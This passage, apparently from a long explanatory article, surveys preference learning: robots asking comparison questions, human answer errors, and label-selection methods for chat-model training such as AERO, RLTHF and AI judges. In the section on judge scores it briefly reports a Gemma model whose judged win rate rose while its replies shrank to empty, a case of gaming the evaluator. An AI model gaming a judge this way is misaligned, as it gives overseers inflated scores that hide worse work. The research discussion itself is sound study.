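The robot then shows the person two paths and asks which is better, choosing the pair with the highest expected information gain. Since most of its uncertainty is now about the laptop, it tends to choose paths that pass the laptop at different distances. It can also explain that it is unsure about the distance to the laptop and ask the person to focus on that. If it does, it interprets the answer as if the person ignored everything else.

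### What directing attention gains and loses

The simulations covered the coffee task and one in which the arm carried a sharp utensil near a stove and a person. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features. The researchers scored each method by the true reward of the 20 paths it rated highest. Averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features, editing the beliefs beat the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove task, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

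Much of the gain came from discarding misleading evidence. A version that only pushed the irrelevant weights towards zero did better than the standard method but worse than the full one. But when the robot mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, the editing discarded good information, and the robot needed several answers to replace it.

Explanations caused a more serious problem. With one neglected feature, the robot that used both edited beliefs and explanations improved at first, then got worse as it asked more questions. An answer about the laptop alone can show that more distance is better, but not how much extra tilt is acceptable in exchange for ten more centimetres. The method also requires the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1. If repeated answers push the laptop's weight up to 0.9, the weight for keeping the mug upright cannot exceed 0.44, however much the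 person cares about spills.

Twelve people then answered the robot's questions about the coffee task, ten questions for each of two neglected features. Every participant tried all four combinations of edited or unedited beliefs, with or without explanations. Edited beliefs and explanations each improved the learned reward by similar amounts, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also lowered participants' workload ratings from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale.

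Explanations helped with real people, even though explanations without edited beliefs had made the robot do worse than the standard method in simulation. This is likely because the simulated person already weighed all the features properly, so directing their attention could only take information away. A real person watching two robot arms move probably can't keep track of four features at once. The study also stopped after ten questions, perhaps too early for the harm to appear. Some participants noticed the problem anyway. One was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features without help.

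The study tested only part of the system. The researchers told the robot which feature the teacher had neglected, used a program to produce the demonstrations, and gave the participants four objectives to convey. The study therefore tested whether people can answer such questions, but not whether the robot would have asked the right ones after watching a real person teach.

### Asking for another demonstration

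In their earlier paper, Merker and colleagues had the robot ask for new demonstrations of the neglected feature instead of comparisons. Twelve people guided a real arm by hand. The robot either asked for more demonstrations without any guidance, first showed what it had learned so far, or named the feature it was unsure about. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its current behaviour. Participants who watched that behaviour often misjudged which feature the robot had failed to learn.

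Even the small gain from naming the feature depended on the robot treating the new demonstrations as stronger evidence about that feature and weaker evidence about the others. Without this weighting, the score fell by 0.017 even with the explanation. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The explanation therefore seems to have helped largely by letting the robot assume what the person was attending to.

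Naming the feature did not reduce the workload of giving demonstrations. People rated comparisons much less physically demanding than moving the arm by hand, at an average of 3.8 out of 100 against 31.7. But the ratings came from different groups of people, and the difference in overall workload was not statistically significant.

### Questions that people can answer

Choosing questions by information gain has another advantage when people make mistakes. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that has to learn how fast its user wants it to move. It starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be the user's favourite. It could ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A perfect answer would rule out half of the range, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart.

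Asking the user to choose between 2.5 and 7.5 would divide the range at 5, just as asking about 4.9 and 5.1 does. Suppose the user's favourite speed is 8 metres per second, and a speed loses one point of reward for every metre per second it differs from the favourite. Under the noisy-choice model, the user would pick 7.5 over 2.5 more than 99% of the time, but 5.1 over 4.9 only 55% of the time. Averaged over all possible favourites, the question about 2.5 and 7.5 yields about 0.74 bits of information, and the question about 4.9 and 5.1 yields about 0.007.

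A popular method called volume removal would nevertheless rate these two questions equally. For each possible answer, it multiplies each candidate goal's probability by the chance that someone with that goal would give that answer. It then chooses the question for which the total of these products is expected to fall furthest. If the options are indistinguishable, each answer has a 50% chance under every candidate, so the total falls by half, the largest fall possible with two options. But every candidate's probability has halved, so their relative probabilities are unchanged and the robot has learned nothing. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options always gets the top score.

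Information gain gives a question with identical options a score of zero because it subtracts the person's own uncertainty about the answer. In a study with 15 people using driving and throwing simulators and 12 using a real robot, participants found the questions chosen by information gain easier. In the simulators, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

The researchers also derive a rule for when the robot should stop asking. Each question has a penalty, which might reflect the time it takes to answer, and the robot stops when no question's information gain exceeds its penalty. Looking one question ahead is enough here because, if each answer depends only on the person's goal and independent slips, earlier answers can never increase the number of bits a later one is expected to provide. It failed in the shirt-buying example because learning the colour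 made the answer about the size more valuable.

### How people get comparisons wrong

The noisy-choice model covers only one kind of mistake. For *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated teachers to test how well learning methods cope with other kinds of mistake. Each teacher compares two short clips of a robot's behaviour.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more reward |
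| Stoc | Follows the noisy-choice model |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however far apart the clips are |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of a clip than to the beginning |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal if their rewards are close |

Two leading methods learned fairly well from teachers whose answers were always correct, but often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake. On the difficult task of teaching a four-legged robot to walk, the methods learned more from Skip and Equal than from the perfect Oracle, possibly because Oracle always picks a winner. Even when two clips are nearly identical, the learner then treats one as clearly better.

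The teachers always give the same kind of answer, but real people also contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between replies to their own past questions to a chatbot. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one reply much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. This fits the idea that people make more mistakes when the options are close, though the sample is small.

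If the two answers are independent and each is right with probability p, they match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A match rate of 68.0% then implies that each answer is right about 80% of the time, and 58.6% implies about 71%. These estimates are rough because a change to "about the same" also counted as a mismatch. Scores can also vary. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Some of these people may have had no settled view.

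How people behave while answering can indicate which answers to trust. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two replies before choosing between them. People who agreed with each other were more likely to reread, while those who disagreed were more likely to switch between the replies at least twice, which the paper interprets as indecision. A learner could give less weight to answers that follow such switching, without asking any more questions.

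### "About equal" and "I don't know"

Letting people say that two options are about equal is a simple way to reduce errors. Bıyık and colleagues add this option to the noisy-choice model with a setting δ, the smallest difference that a person notices:

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + r(B) − r(A)))

The formula for B is the same with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". Suppose A is better by 2. Without the "about equal" option, the person wrongly picks B 12% of the time. With that option and δ set to 1, they pick A 73% of the time, B 5% and "about equal" 22%. In simulations, adding the option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers.

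"I don't know" can be informative too. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) studies a person who sometimes abstains and sometimes gives a wrong label. If the owner of the kitchen robot is more likely to abstain about plates near the cut-off, the robot can use the abstentions to find it. The paper's algorithm repeatedly asks about the points a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way along the remaining interval. If the owner abstains significantly less often at the quarter point than in the middle, the cut-off must be closer to the middle, so the robot discards the first quarter of the interval. It does the same at the other end, and also uses any significant majority among the labels to narrow the interval.

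Abstaining can be far better than guessing. Yan and colleagues compare a person who abstains more often as questions get closer to the cut-off with one who guesses at random on the same share of questions. If finding the cut-off to within ε takes about 1/ε^γ questions with the first person, it takes about 1/ε^(2γ) with the second. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 100 questions against 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. But if the owner abstains equally often across a stretch of the range, the abstentions don't help locate the cut-off within that stretch.

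Yan and colleagues write that an abstention never misleads the learner, which is true under their assumption that people abstain at least as often near the cut-off as further away. *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019) considers people who abstain because of a blind spot, such as a subject they know nothing about. If the owner can't judge plates with dried sauce, and most of those are rated around 0.8, a robot that treats abstentions as a sign that the cut-off is near would look for it in the wrong place.

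### The value of an unreliable answer

In the earlier payoff table, with R1 and R2 equally likely, a perfect answer was worth 3 because it raised the score from the compromise's 7 to 10. Acting on a wrong answer scores 0. If the answer is right 80% of the time, following it scores 8 on average, so the answer is worth 1. If it is right 70% of the time, following it scores 7 on average, the same as the compromise, so the answer is worth nothing.

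| How often each answer is right | Value of one answer | Value of two independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 1 | 1.64 |
| 90% | 2 | 2.36 |
| 100% | 3 | 3 |

If the person answers correctly 70% of the time, a single answer is worth nothing to the agent, but two together are worth something. The two answers agree 58% of the time, and when they agree they are right 84% of the time, so the agent follows them. When they disagree, it falls back on the compromise. An agent that considered only the value of the next answer would never ask the first question. Based on estimates from the repeated chat comparisons, an average answer would be worth about 1 here, and an answer from someone with only a slight preference less than 0.1.

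### When asking again doesn't help

The second answer is valuable only if its errors are independent of the first answer's. Suppose a person misjudges 30% of such questions, the same way every time. Five identical answers are still right only 70% of the time, and their value is still zero. But an agent that assumed independent errors would be almost 99% sure after hearing them, so it would give up the compromise and take a 30% risk of scoring nothing. Asking the same person again can't reveal this problem, because their answer won't change.

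Asking several people helps with errors they don't share. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) studied ratings of text and audio. For audio, moderate reliability took three or four raters per item, and good reliability meant about nine times the cost of a single rating. Listeners also had a recency bias, so the order of the options affected their judgement. Adding listeners would not remove this bias if they all heard the options in the same order, but reversing the order for half of them would cancel much of it. Order bias can depend on the format, since *Tracing How Annotators Think* found no tendency to favour the first or the second of two written replies.

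Choosing the right person to ask can take less effort than asking many people. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that selects cases and assigns them to labellers together, to limit expected errors. This helps when one person is good at the cases another gets wrong, but not when everyone gets the same cases wrong.

### A false model of people's mistakes

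A learner that misjudges how reliable people are can do worse by asking than by not asking. Suppose an agent using the payoff table thinks answers are right 90% of the time, but they are right only 60% of the time. It follows the answer, expecting to score 9, but averages 6, one point less than the compromise it would have chosen without asking. If it instead thinks answers are right 60% of the time when they are right 90% of the time, it ignores the answer and averages 2 points less than it would have by following it.

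A robot can also infer the wrong goal if it assumes the wrong model of how people make errors. *Human irrationality* (2021) considers a short-sighted person who walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. A robot that assumes the noisy-choice model would conclude that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one. In the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong model did much more harm than the irrational behaviour itself. Some kinds of irrationality even made the goal easier to learn if the robot knew about them.

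How accurate the model needs to be is a harder question. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny error in the model can lead to a very large error in the learned reward. Their proof constructs a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but differs at precisely the actions recorded in the data. Real people are unlikely to differ from the model in such a contrived way, so Hong and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result:

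average squared error in the reward's weights ≤ (2/c) × average gap between the model and the person

The gap measures how much the person's probabilities for each action differ from the model's, and c depends on how sharply the evidence favours some weights over others. If better research on human behaviour halves the gap, it halves this limit on the error. In experiments with grid worlds and a moon-landing game, some using data from real people, small errors in the model also did not lead to large errors in the reward.

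The result requires that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less likely to choose it over one they liked less, and Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where this fails. They also assume that only one set of weights fits the data. This isn't true for the coffee robot, whose demonstrations fit every possible weight for the laptop. With a perfect model of the person's attention, the robot could learn that it needs to ask about the laptop, but not what the answer will be.

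Developers can also try to make people's answers fit the model instead of improving the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) use a driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Each move costs a point, a coin earns one point and reaching the goal earns 50. Suppose one clip shows a car picking up a coin while driving away from the goal, and another shows a car heading straight for the goal but not yet reaching it. The first car has scored more so far, but the second has made better decisions. A learner that assumes people compare scores will misinterpret the answers of someone who compares decisions.

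The researchers tried showing people the relevant numbers, training them to compare clips in a particular way, and changing only the wording of the question. The first two brought answers close to the chosen model. Showing the numbers is impractical outside an experiment because it requires knowing the reward the learner is supposed to find. The training failed for one of the models when people had to apply it to a new task, possibly because they were tired. Changing the wording worked for some models and settings but not others.

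## Chat models and the comparisons on which reward models disagree

Chat models also learn from choices between two options, a method that spread after Christiano, Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of short clips of simulated robots and Atari games and picked the better clip. The researchers trained several reward models on these choices and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. The results were mixed. In some tasks this method did worse than picking pairs at random, and the researchers suggested that choosing pairs by value of information would work better.

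For a chat model, a comparison consists of a prompt and two replies. The reward model scores both replies, the noisy-choice model gives the probability of each choice, and training adjusts the reward model to reduce

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the reply the person chose)

If the model scores the chosen reply one point higher than the other, this probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen reply one point lower, the loss is 1.31, so training makes a larger correction.

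The chat model then learns to write replies that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and trains the chat model to make chosen replies more probable and rejected ones less probable. In online DPO, the replies come from the current version of the chat model, so each round of training needs new labels.

### How AERO decides which prompts need a label

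Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, use disagreement to decide which prompts go to the oracle, which in their experiments is a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Their ensemble has 20 small scoring heads on top of one shared language network. Each head starts from different random settings, and training keeps pulling it back towards them so that the heads stay different. AERO handles each batch of 128 prompts as follows:

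1. The chat model writes 20 replies to each prompt.
2. Each head votes for the reply it scores highest.
3. AERO measures how split the votes are and divides the prompts into a contested group and an agreed group.
4. For each contested prompt, the oracle compares two replies. One is the favourite of a randomly drawn head. The other is the reply for which the heads differ most about the gap between the two.
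5. For each agreed prompt, AERO takes the pair on which the ensemble's average prediction is most confident, and uses that prediction as the label.
6. The chat model trains on both sets of labels, and the ensemble trains only on the oracle's.

The measure in step 3 is vote entropy, which researchers have long used in query by committee. It is the entropy of the replies' vote shares, calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose 12 heads vote for one reply, 5 for another and 3 for a third. The shares are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, so the vote entropy is 0.31 + 0.35 + 0.28 = 0.94. A unanimous vote gives 0, and a 19–1 vote gives 0.20. In one training run, the median was about 0.41, and the most contested tenth of prompts had values above about 1.04.

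AERO finds the dividing line with Otsu's method, which comes from image processing. It tries every possible split of the batch and keeps the one with the highest value of

share of prompts below × share above × (difference between the two groups' averages)²

For four prompts with vote entropies of 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.1, splitting them in the middle gives a between-group variance of 0.20 and the other two splits give 0.10, so the dividing line falls between 0.2 and 0.9. Because the line is recalculated for each batch, developers don't have to set it by hand.

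### Which disagreements a label can settle

An ensemble's prediction about a comparison can be uncertain for two reasons. The ensemble may lack relevant training data, for example if the prompt is about tenancy law and none of the training comparisons were. Or neither response may be better, as with two equally good birthday messages. Researchers call the first epistemic uncertainty and the second aleatoric uncertainty. The table shows how each can look in an ensemble of 20 heads.

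| Comparison | Predicted chance that a person prefers reply A | Average over the heads | Average entropy of the heads' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenancy law | 95% from ten heads, 5% from the other ten | 50% | 0.20 |
| Birthday messages | 50% from every head | 50% | 0.69 |

The average prediction is 50% in both cases, and its entropy is 0.69. Subtracting the last column gives the expected information gain, which is 0.49 for the legal question (0.71 bits) and zero for the birthday messages. A label for the legal question will show that half of the heads are badly wrong. For the birthday messages, a label records only which one somebody happened to pick, and a thousand such labels would just confirm that people are evenly split.

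Vote entropy can't distinguish these cases, because tiny differences between heads can split the votes 10–10 when two replies are almost equally good. AERO therefore also discards any pair where the heads' predictions have an average entropy above 0.6. A single head reaches that level when it gives each reply at least a 29% chance of being preferred. If a prompt has no suitable pair left, AERO drops it.

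The filter is imperfect, because a head that has learned very little also predicts something close to 50%. Singhal and colleagues left it off for the first eight batches, while the oracle labeled everything. When they switched it on, it at first removed far more examples per batch than the 5 to 10 it removed later. Some of those early removals were probably comparisons that the heads had not yet learned about, where a label could have helped. Without the filter, the chat model did only slightly worse in the second half of training.

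AERO avoids a more serious problem by not training the ensemble on its own labels. If the heads trained on their average prediction, they would grow more alike and more confident, even where they were wrong. They would then vote unanimously, and AERO would stop sending those prompts to the oracle. This risk is real because the oracle agreed with only 76.4% of the 6,381 ensemble labels that the researchers checked, even though AERO had picked those comparisons for low disagreement and high confidence.

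### What AERO gained

The table compares AERO with ordinary online DPO and with SEA, an earlier method that uses a similar ensemble but doesn't pick prompts by disagreement. The percentages are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares each reply with a reference reply. They are corrected for the judge's preference for long replies. The number of oracle labels is in brackets.

| Chat model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
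|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA and did at least as well, although its win rate was clearly higher only on Qwen. The 8-billion-parameter result comes from one training run. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, that model scored 17.0% before training with AERO and 17.2% after, a difference well within the margin of error.

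Online DPO is a weak baseline here because it generates two replies per prompt instead of 20. Three runs of the smallest model also took about 67 hours of GPU time with online DPO, compared with about 160 with AERO. In a fairer test, the same share of prompts went to the oracle but were chosen at random. Averaged over three runs, AERO had a higher win rate than random selection at every number of labels.

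However, random routing changes two things at once, because it uses oracle labels on prompts that the ensemble already handles well and also has the ensemble label prompts on which it is uncertain. Part of AERO's advantage may come from keeping the ensemble's wrong labels out of the training data, which would help even if the oracle's labels for the uncertain prompts were no more informative than its other labels.

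AERO may also use more labels than necessary. In a single run, sending only the most contested 15% of prompts to the oracle gave a win rate of 66.2% against the original model, with 10,400 labels. The standard version reached about 64% with 27,000 labels.

### A test in which random choice did as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reached a much less encouraging conclusion with chat models of up to 7 billion parameters. Its active method first picks the prompts for which the chat model's replies are least predictable, then labels the pairs of replies with the largest gap in implicit reward. This gap measures how much more one reply's probability has risen during training than the other's.

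Active selection brought no consistent benefit over choosing pairs at random. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GPT-5 as the judge had a 54.7% win rate against the starting model with random selection, and 49.0% with active selection. Active selection also took about 181 seconds per round of labelling and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection.

Active selection sometimes made training steadier. With one safety-trained judge, randomly chosen pairs lowered a small Gemma model's accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 percentage points over three runs, while actively chosen pairs left it almost unchanged. But for a Llama model that learned general instruction-following from a weak judge, active selection lowered accuracy by 9.4 points and random selection raised it by 1.1.

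Oh and colleagues suggest that modern language models learn so much in their initial training that almost any sample of their own replies is informative enough. This can't be the whole explanation, because Singhal and colleagues used models of similar size and age and still found that routing by disagreement beat random routing. The two teams also tested different methods. Oh and colleagues didn't use an ensemble, so their result is weak evidence about disagreement between reward models. Their method also had no second, less reliable source of labels, so it could not gain by keeping bad guesses out of the training data.

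### A useful pair or an informative answer

The selection rule probably explains more of the conflict. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected replies to each prompt from 30 language models and compared several ways of choosing two replies per prompt for an AI judge to label. It used each resulting data set both to fine-tune a chat model with DPO and to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

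| Which two replies | Chat model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| The pair with the most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always one from a large Qwen model and one from a tiny one, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain comparison produced a worse chat model than choosing one at random. It produced a slightly better reward model, but the difference was less than the 0.02 that the researchers treat as significant. Choosing one with a large gap produced a much better chat model, and 5,000 to 10,000 such comparisons worked better than 60,000 random ones.

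Melikidze and colleagues explain that pairing a good reply with a poor one gives a clear training signal, while pairing two strong replies gives a noisy one. But when one reply is much better, the answer is usually easy to predict, so the label reveals little about which reward function is right. For the data set in the last row of the table, the researchers collected no judgements and simply assumed that the large model's reply was better. This data set produced the best chat model and by far the worst reward model. A high score for a fine-tuned chat model is therefore poor evidence that a method selects good questions about what people want.

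The rule that Oh and colleagues tested also favours large gaps, so something else must explain why it failed. They took all their replies from a single chat model and measured the gap with that model's own implicit reward. The 30 models, by contrast, differed widely in size and ability, which probably made the gaps larger and easier to identify.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, found a smaller benefit from a related rule. They used one reward model to rank prompts by how clearly their replies differed in quality, then trained on the top half. On AlpacaEval, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way had a win rate of 36.2%, compared with 34.9% when trained on a random half. For a Mistral model, the figures were 31.2% and 31.0%. In another experiment, training on the top 10% of prompts gave slightly better results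 than training on the full data set. Guo and colleagues describe the labels in that experiment as human, but they came from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI judgements.

### When a close call is worth asking about

AERO throws close calls away, yet there is a mathematical case for spending most of the labels on them. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, set out to predict the winner of every comparison in a fixed set. For each comparison, their method estimates the gap between the two scores and a margin of error, and it asks about the comparison with the highest value of

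margin of error − size of the estimated gap

Suppose one gap is 3 ± 2 and another is 0.2 ± 0.6. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so the winner is settled and the value is −1. The second range includes zero, so the winner is still uncertain. Its value is 0.4, so the method selects the second comparison to ask about.

As with the kitchen robot, near-ties take more answers to settle, and a gap one-tenth the size takes about 100 times as many. If 99 of 100 unrelated comparisons have a gap of 1 and the other has a gap of 0.1, a method that always asks about the least precise estimate spreads its questions almost evenly and needs about 100/0.1², or 10,000, answers, ignoring constants and logarithms. Zhao and Jun's method stops asking about each comparison once its winner is clear, so it needs about 100 + 1/0.1², or 200.

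They also prove an instance-dependent guarantee for a more elaborate version of the method. Its bound on the number of labels depends on the gaps in the comparisons at hand, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. If the gaps aren't too large, the bound's main term is within a constant factor of the fewest labels any method could need. The proof assumes that a reply's score is a weighted sum of known features and that there are no exact ties, because settling a tie would take infinitely many labels.

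In the example, half of the 200 labels go to one comparison in which people prefer the better reply only 52.5% of the time. This allocation makes sense if the aim is to rank every pair correctly. But if the aim is a chat model that gives good replies, choosing the worse reply here loses only 0.1 points of reward, so it is better to use the labels on other comparisons, as AERO does.

On a standard set of comparisons about helpful and harmless replies, reward models trained on comparisons chosen by a simpler version of Zhao and Jun's method predicted the preferred reply with higher average accuracy over 50 runs than those trained using random selection or four other methods. Zhao and Jun trained only a final scoring layer on top of a fixed 2-billion-parameter model. They leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves a chat model trained with it.

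### Scores from the judge that gave the labels

Many of these comparisons rely on win rates judged by the same model that supplied the labels. In one run by Oh and colleagues, a Gemma model's win rate rose above 70% while its replies kept getting shorter. By the end, its replies to all 16 test prompts were empty.

The evidence for AERO's advantage over random routing also comes from win rates judged by its own oracle. These win rates can reasonably test whether a method learns the oracle's preferences from fewer labels, but they can't show whether people would prefer the result. The oracle also gives the same answer every time, so AERO hasn't been tested on the inconsistent answers that its filter for close calls should help with.

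### Mistakes that every member shares

Even a perfect rule for choosing comparisons by model disagreement can help only as far as disagreement predicts mistakes. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) measured this link in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, using five models trained on separate sets of prompts. The models' average picked the same reply as an AI oracle 92.0% of the time where their predictions were closest together, but only 59.4% of the time in the tenth of comparisons on which they disagreed most.

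The error rate was therefore 40.6% in the most contested tenth, compared with 24.3% overall. A developer who labelled that tenth would find about 17% of all the errors, while labelling a random tenth would find 10%. This advantage is useful but modest, and a cruder selection rule or a noisy judge could easily cancel it out. The other 83% of errors lie in comparisons on which the models disagree less. AERO's heads may share even more mistakes than these five models, because the heads all process the replies through the same language network and train on the same labels.

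To create more disagreement, Formenti and colleagues trained one language model to write replies and a second to write alternatives that would make an ensemble of reward models disagree about which reply was better. The share of pairs that were both highly contested and wrongly judged by the ensemble rose from 4.4% to 9.6%. In most of these pairs (7.0% of all pairs), the oracle favoured one reply by more than 80 to 20. The researchers haven't yet tested whether labelling such pairs improves the ensemble.

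This search still can't find a mistake that all five models make with equal confidence. Singhal and colleagues found such mistakes in AERO only because they had the oracle check comparisons that the ensemble had already labelled. This is another reason to set aside a few labels for random checks.

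## AI judges that answer in place of people

In the AERO experiments, models both supplied the labels and judged the results. An AI judge is a model that answers queries in place of a person, and its main appeal is its low cost. *JudgeLM* (2023) puts the cost of 100,000 judgements from GPT-4 at about $4,000, or 4 cents each.

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a language model compares replies against a written list of principles and its choices replace human labels about harmlessness. Other researchers extended the idea under the name reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) then argued for using language models to evaluate chatbots too, because human ratings are slow and expensive. The practice spread quickly. Melikidze and colleagues list Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 among the open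 models trained on comparisons scored by AI judges. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges' verdicts as part of reward modelling, data filtering and other stages of training.

### How RLTHF divides the work

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, give the easy comparisons to a model and the hard ones to people. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. The method works as follows:

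1. GPT-4o labels every comparison, using a description of the task, the user's principles and a few examples.
2. A reward model trains on these labels.
3. For each comparison, the program subtracts the reward model's score for the rejected reply from its score for the chosen one, and ranks the comparisons by this gap.
4. The program decides what to do with each comparison from its place in the ranking.
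5. A new reward model trains on the human answers and the most trustworthy AI labels, and the process repeats for several rounds. The last reward model then labels the whole data set.

| Gap between the scores | What happens to GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|
| Large and positive | The program keeps it |
| Middling | The program leaves many of these comparisons out of the next round |
| Small or slightly negative | A person checks it |
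| Large and negative | The program reverses it without asking |

A negative gap means that the reward model's scores contradict a label it was trained on. Wrong labels tend to have negative gaps because the reward model learns the patterns shared by most of the labels, and the mistakes break those patterns. The program uses sharp bends in the curve of ranked gaps to set the boundaries, so it doesn't need human labels for this step. The last boundary is the negative of the first, so if the program accepts labels with a gap above 2, it reverses those with a gap below −2.

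Xu and colleagues tested RLTHF on chatbot replies and on summaries of online posts. With GPT-4o's labels alone, accuracy on new comparisons was 74.7% for the replies and 78.8% for the summaries. People then labelled 6% of the replies and 7% of the summaries, which raised accuracy to 89.6% and 88.0%. On the replies, each human label added 15.9 times as much accuracy as a label on a randomly chosen comparison. Starting from the weaker GPT-4o mini made almost no difference once people had labelled 10% of the data.

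The human labels worked only because the program also limited the influence of GPT-4o's mistakes, by leaving out doubtful comparisons and repeating each human-labelled one four times in the training data. When the researchers switched off both measures, five rounds of human labelling raised accuracy on the replies from 75.0% to only 75.8%, compared with 87.7% when both were on.

They also trained chat models on the finished data sets. The table shows how often each model's output beat that of the same model before this training, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

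| Source of the labels | Replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random comparisons | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF beat a data set labelled entirely by people, which Xu and colleagues attribute to removing careless and biased human labels. They may be right, but an AI judge decided the winners, and it may share some of GPT-4o's preferences. The human answers in RLTHF also came from the same data as the all-human labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do if they spent all day on the comparisons that are hardest for a model.

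The routing rule relies on GPT-4o's mistakes being exceptions. If GPT-4o consistently rated confident replies above correct ones, the reward model would learn to do the same. The wrong labels would then rank at the top, and the few right labels would rank at the bottom, where the program would reverse them. RLTHF has people check only a small sample from the top of the ranking, less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 100 comparisons in 100,000. If 1% of the labels at the top shared a mistake, the check would find about one example, which a developer could easily dismiss as an isolated error.

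### What a judge needs to know

Alice, who forgot to tell her ticket-buying program about red-eye flights, could use a language model as a judge to answer the program's questions for her. If her written instructions rule out red-eye flights, the judge can give the right answer. If they don't mention them, the judge may still predict that most people would pay something to avoid one, but it can't determine that Alice would pay at most $3. A judge trained only on her past bookings would have no more information than the program.

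A judge can therefore choose between candidate goals only if it has relevant information that the learner lacks, such as a written specification or broad knowledge of what people usually want. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a related effect when they trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. Across 12 pairs of models, the strong model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes before this training.

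High overall accuracy doesn't show that a judge has the right information. If a judge tells cows from camels by the background, and 2% of the pictures show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, the judge will agree with people on 98% of the pictures. It will be wrong on the other 2%, which are the only pictures where going by the animal and going by the background give different answers.

Asking such a judge is worse than asking nobody. Suppose the learner considers the two rules equally likely and assumes that the judge is right 95% of the time. After one wrong answer about a cow on sand, the probability of the animal rule falls from 50% to 5%, and after two it falls below 0.3%. A method that discards candidates, like the Cohn-Atlas-Ladner method, would eliminate the correct animal rule after the first such answer.

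### How often judges agree with people

People don't always agree with each other, so the natural standard for an AI judge is how often they do. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) gave people and an AI judge the same written rubric for undesirable behaviour in chatbots. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time.

AI judges do much worse on fine distinctions. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied what chatbots do when a user disagrees with them. On most distinctions, when two people had agreed on a label, the judge chose the same one in 84% to 96% of cases. It did so in only 44.9% of cases when there were four possible labels for what became of the chatbot's original claim. Merging the four into "kept" and "dropped" raised the figure to 85.2%. The difficulty of the question can't fully explain the low figure, because the two people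 had agreed on the answer.

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) compared an AI judge with five people who labelled each reply. All five people agreed on about a quarter of the replies. On those replies, the judge matched their verdict 93% of the time when it had two options, and 63% of the time on a finer scale. The judge did worse on replies where people agreed less with each other.

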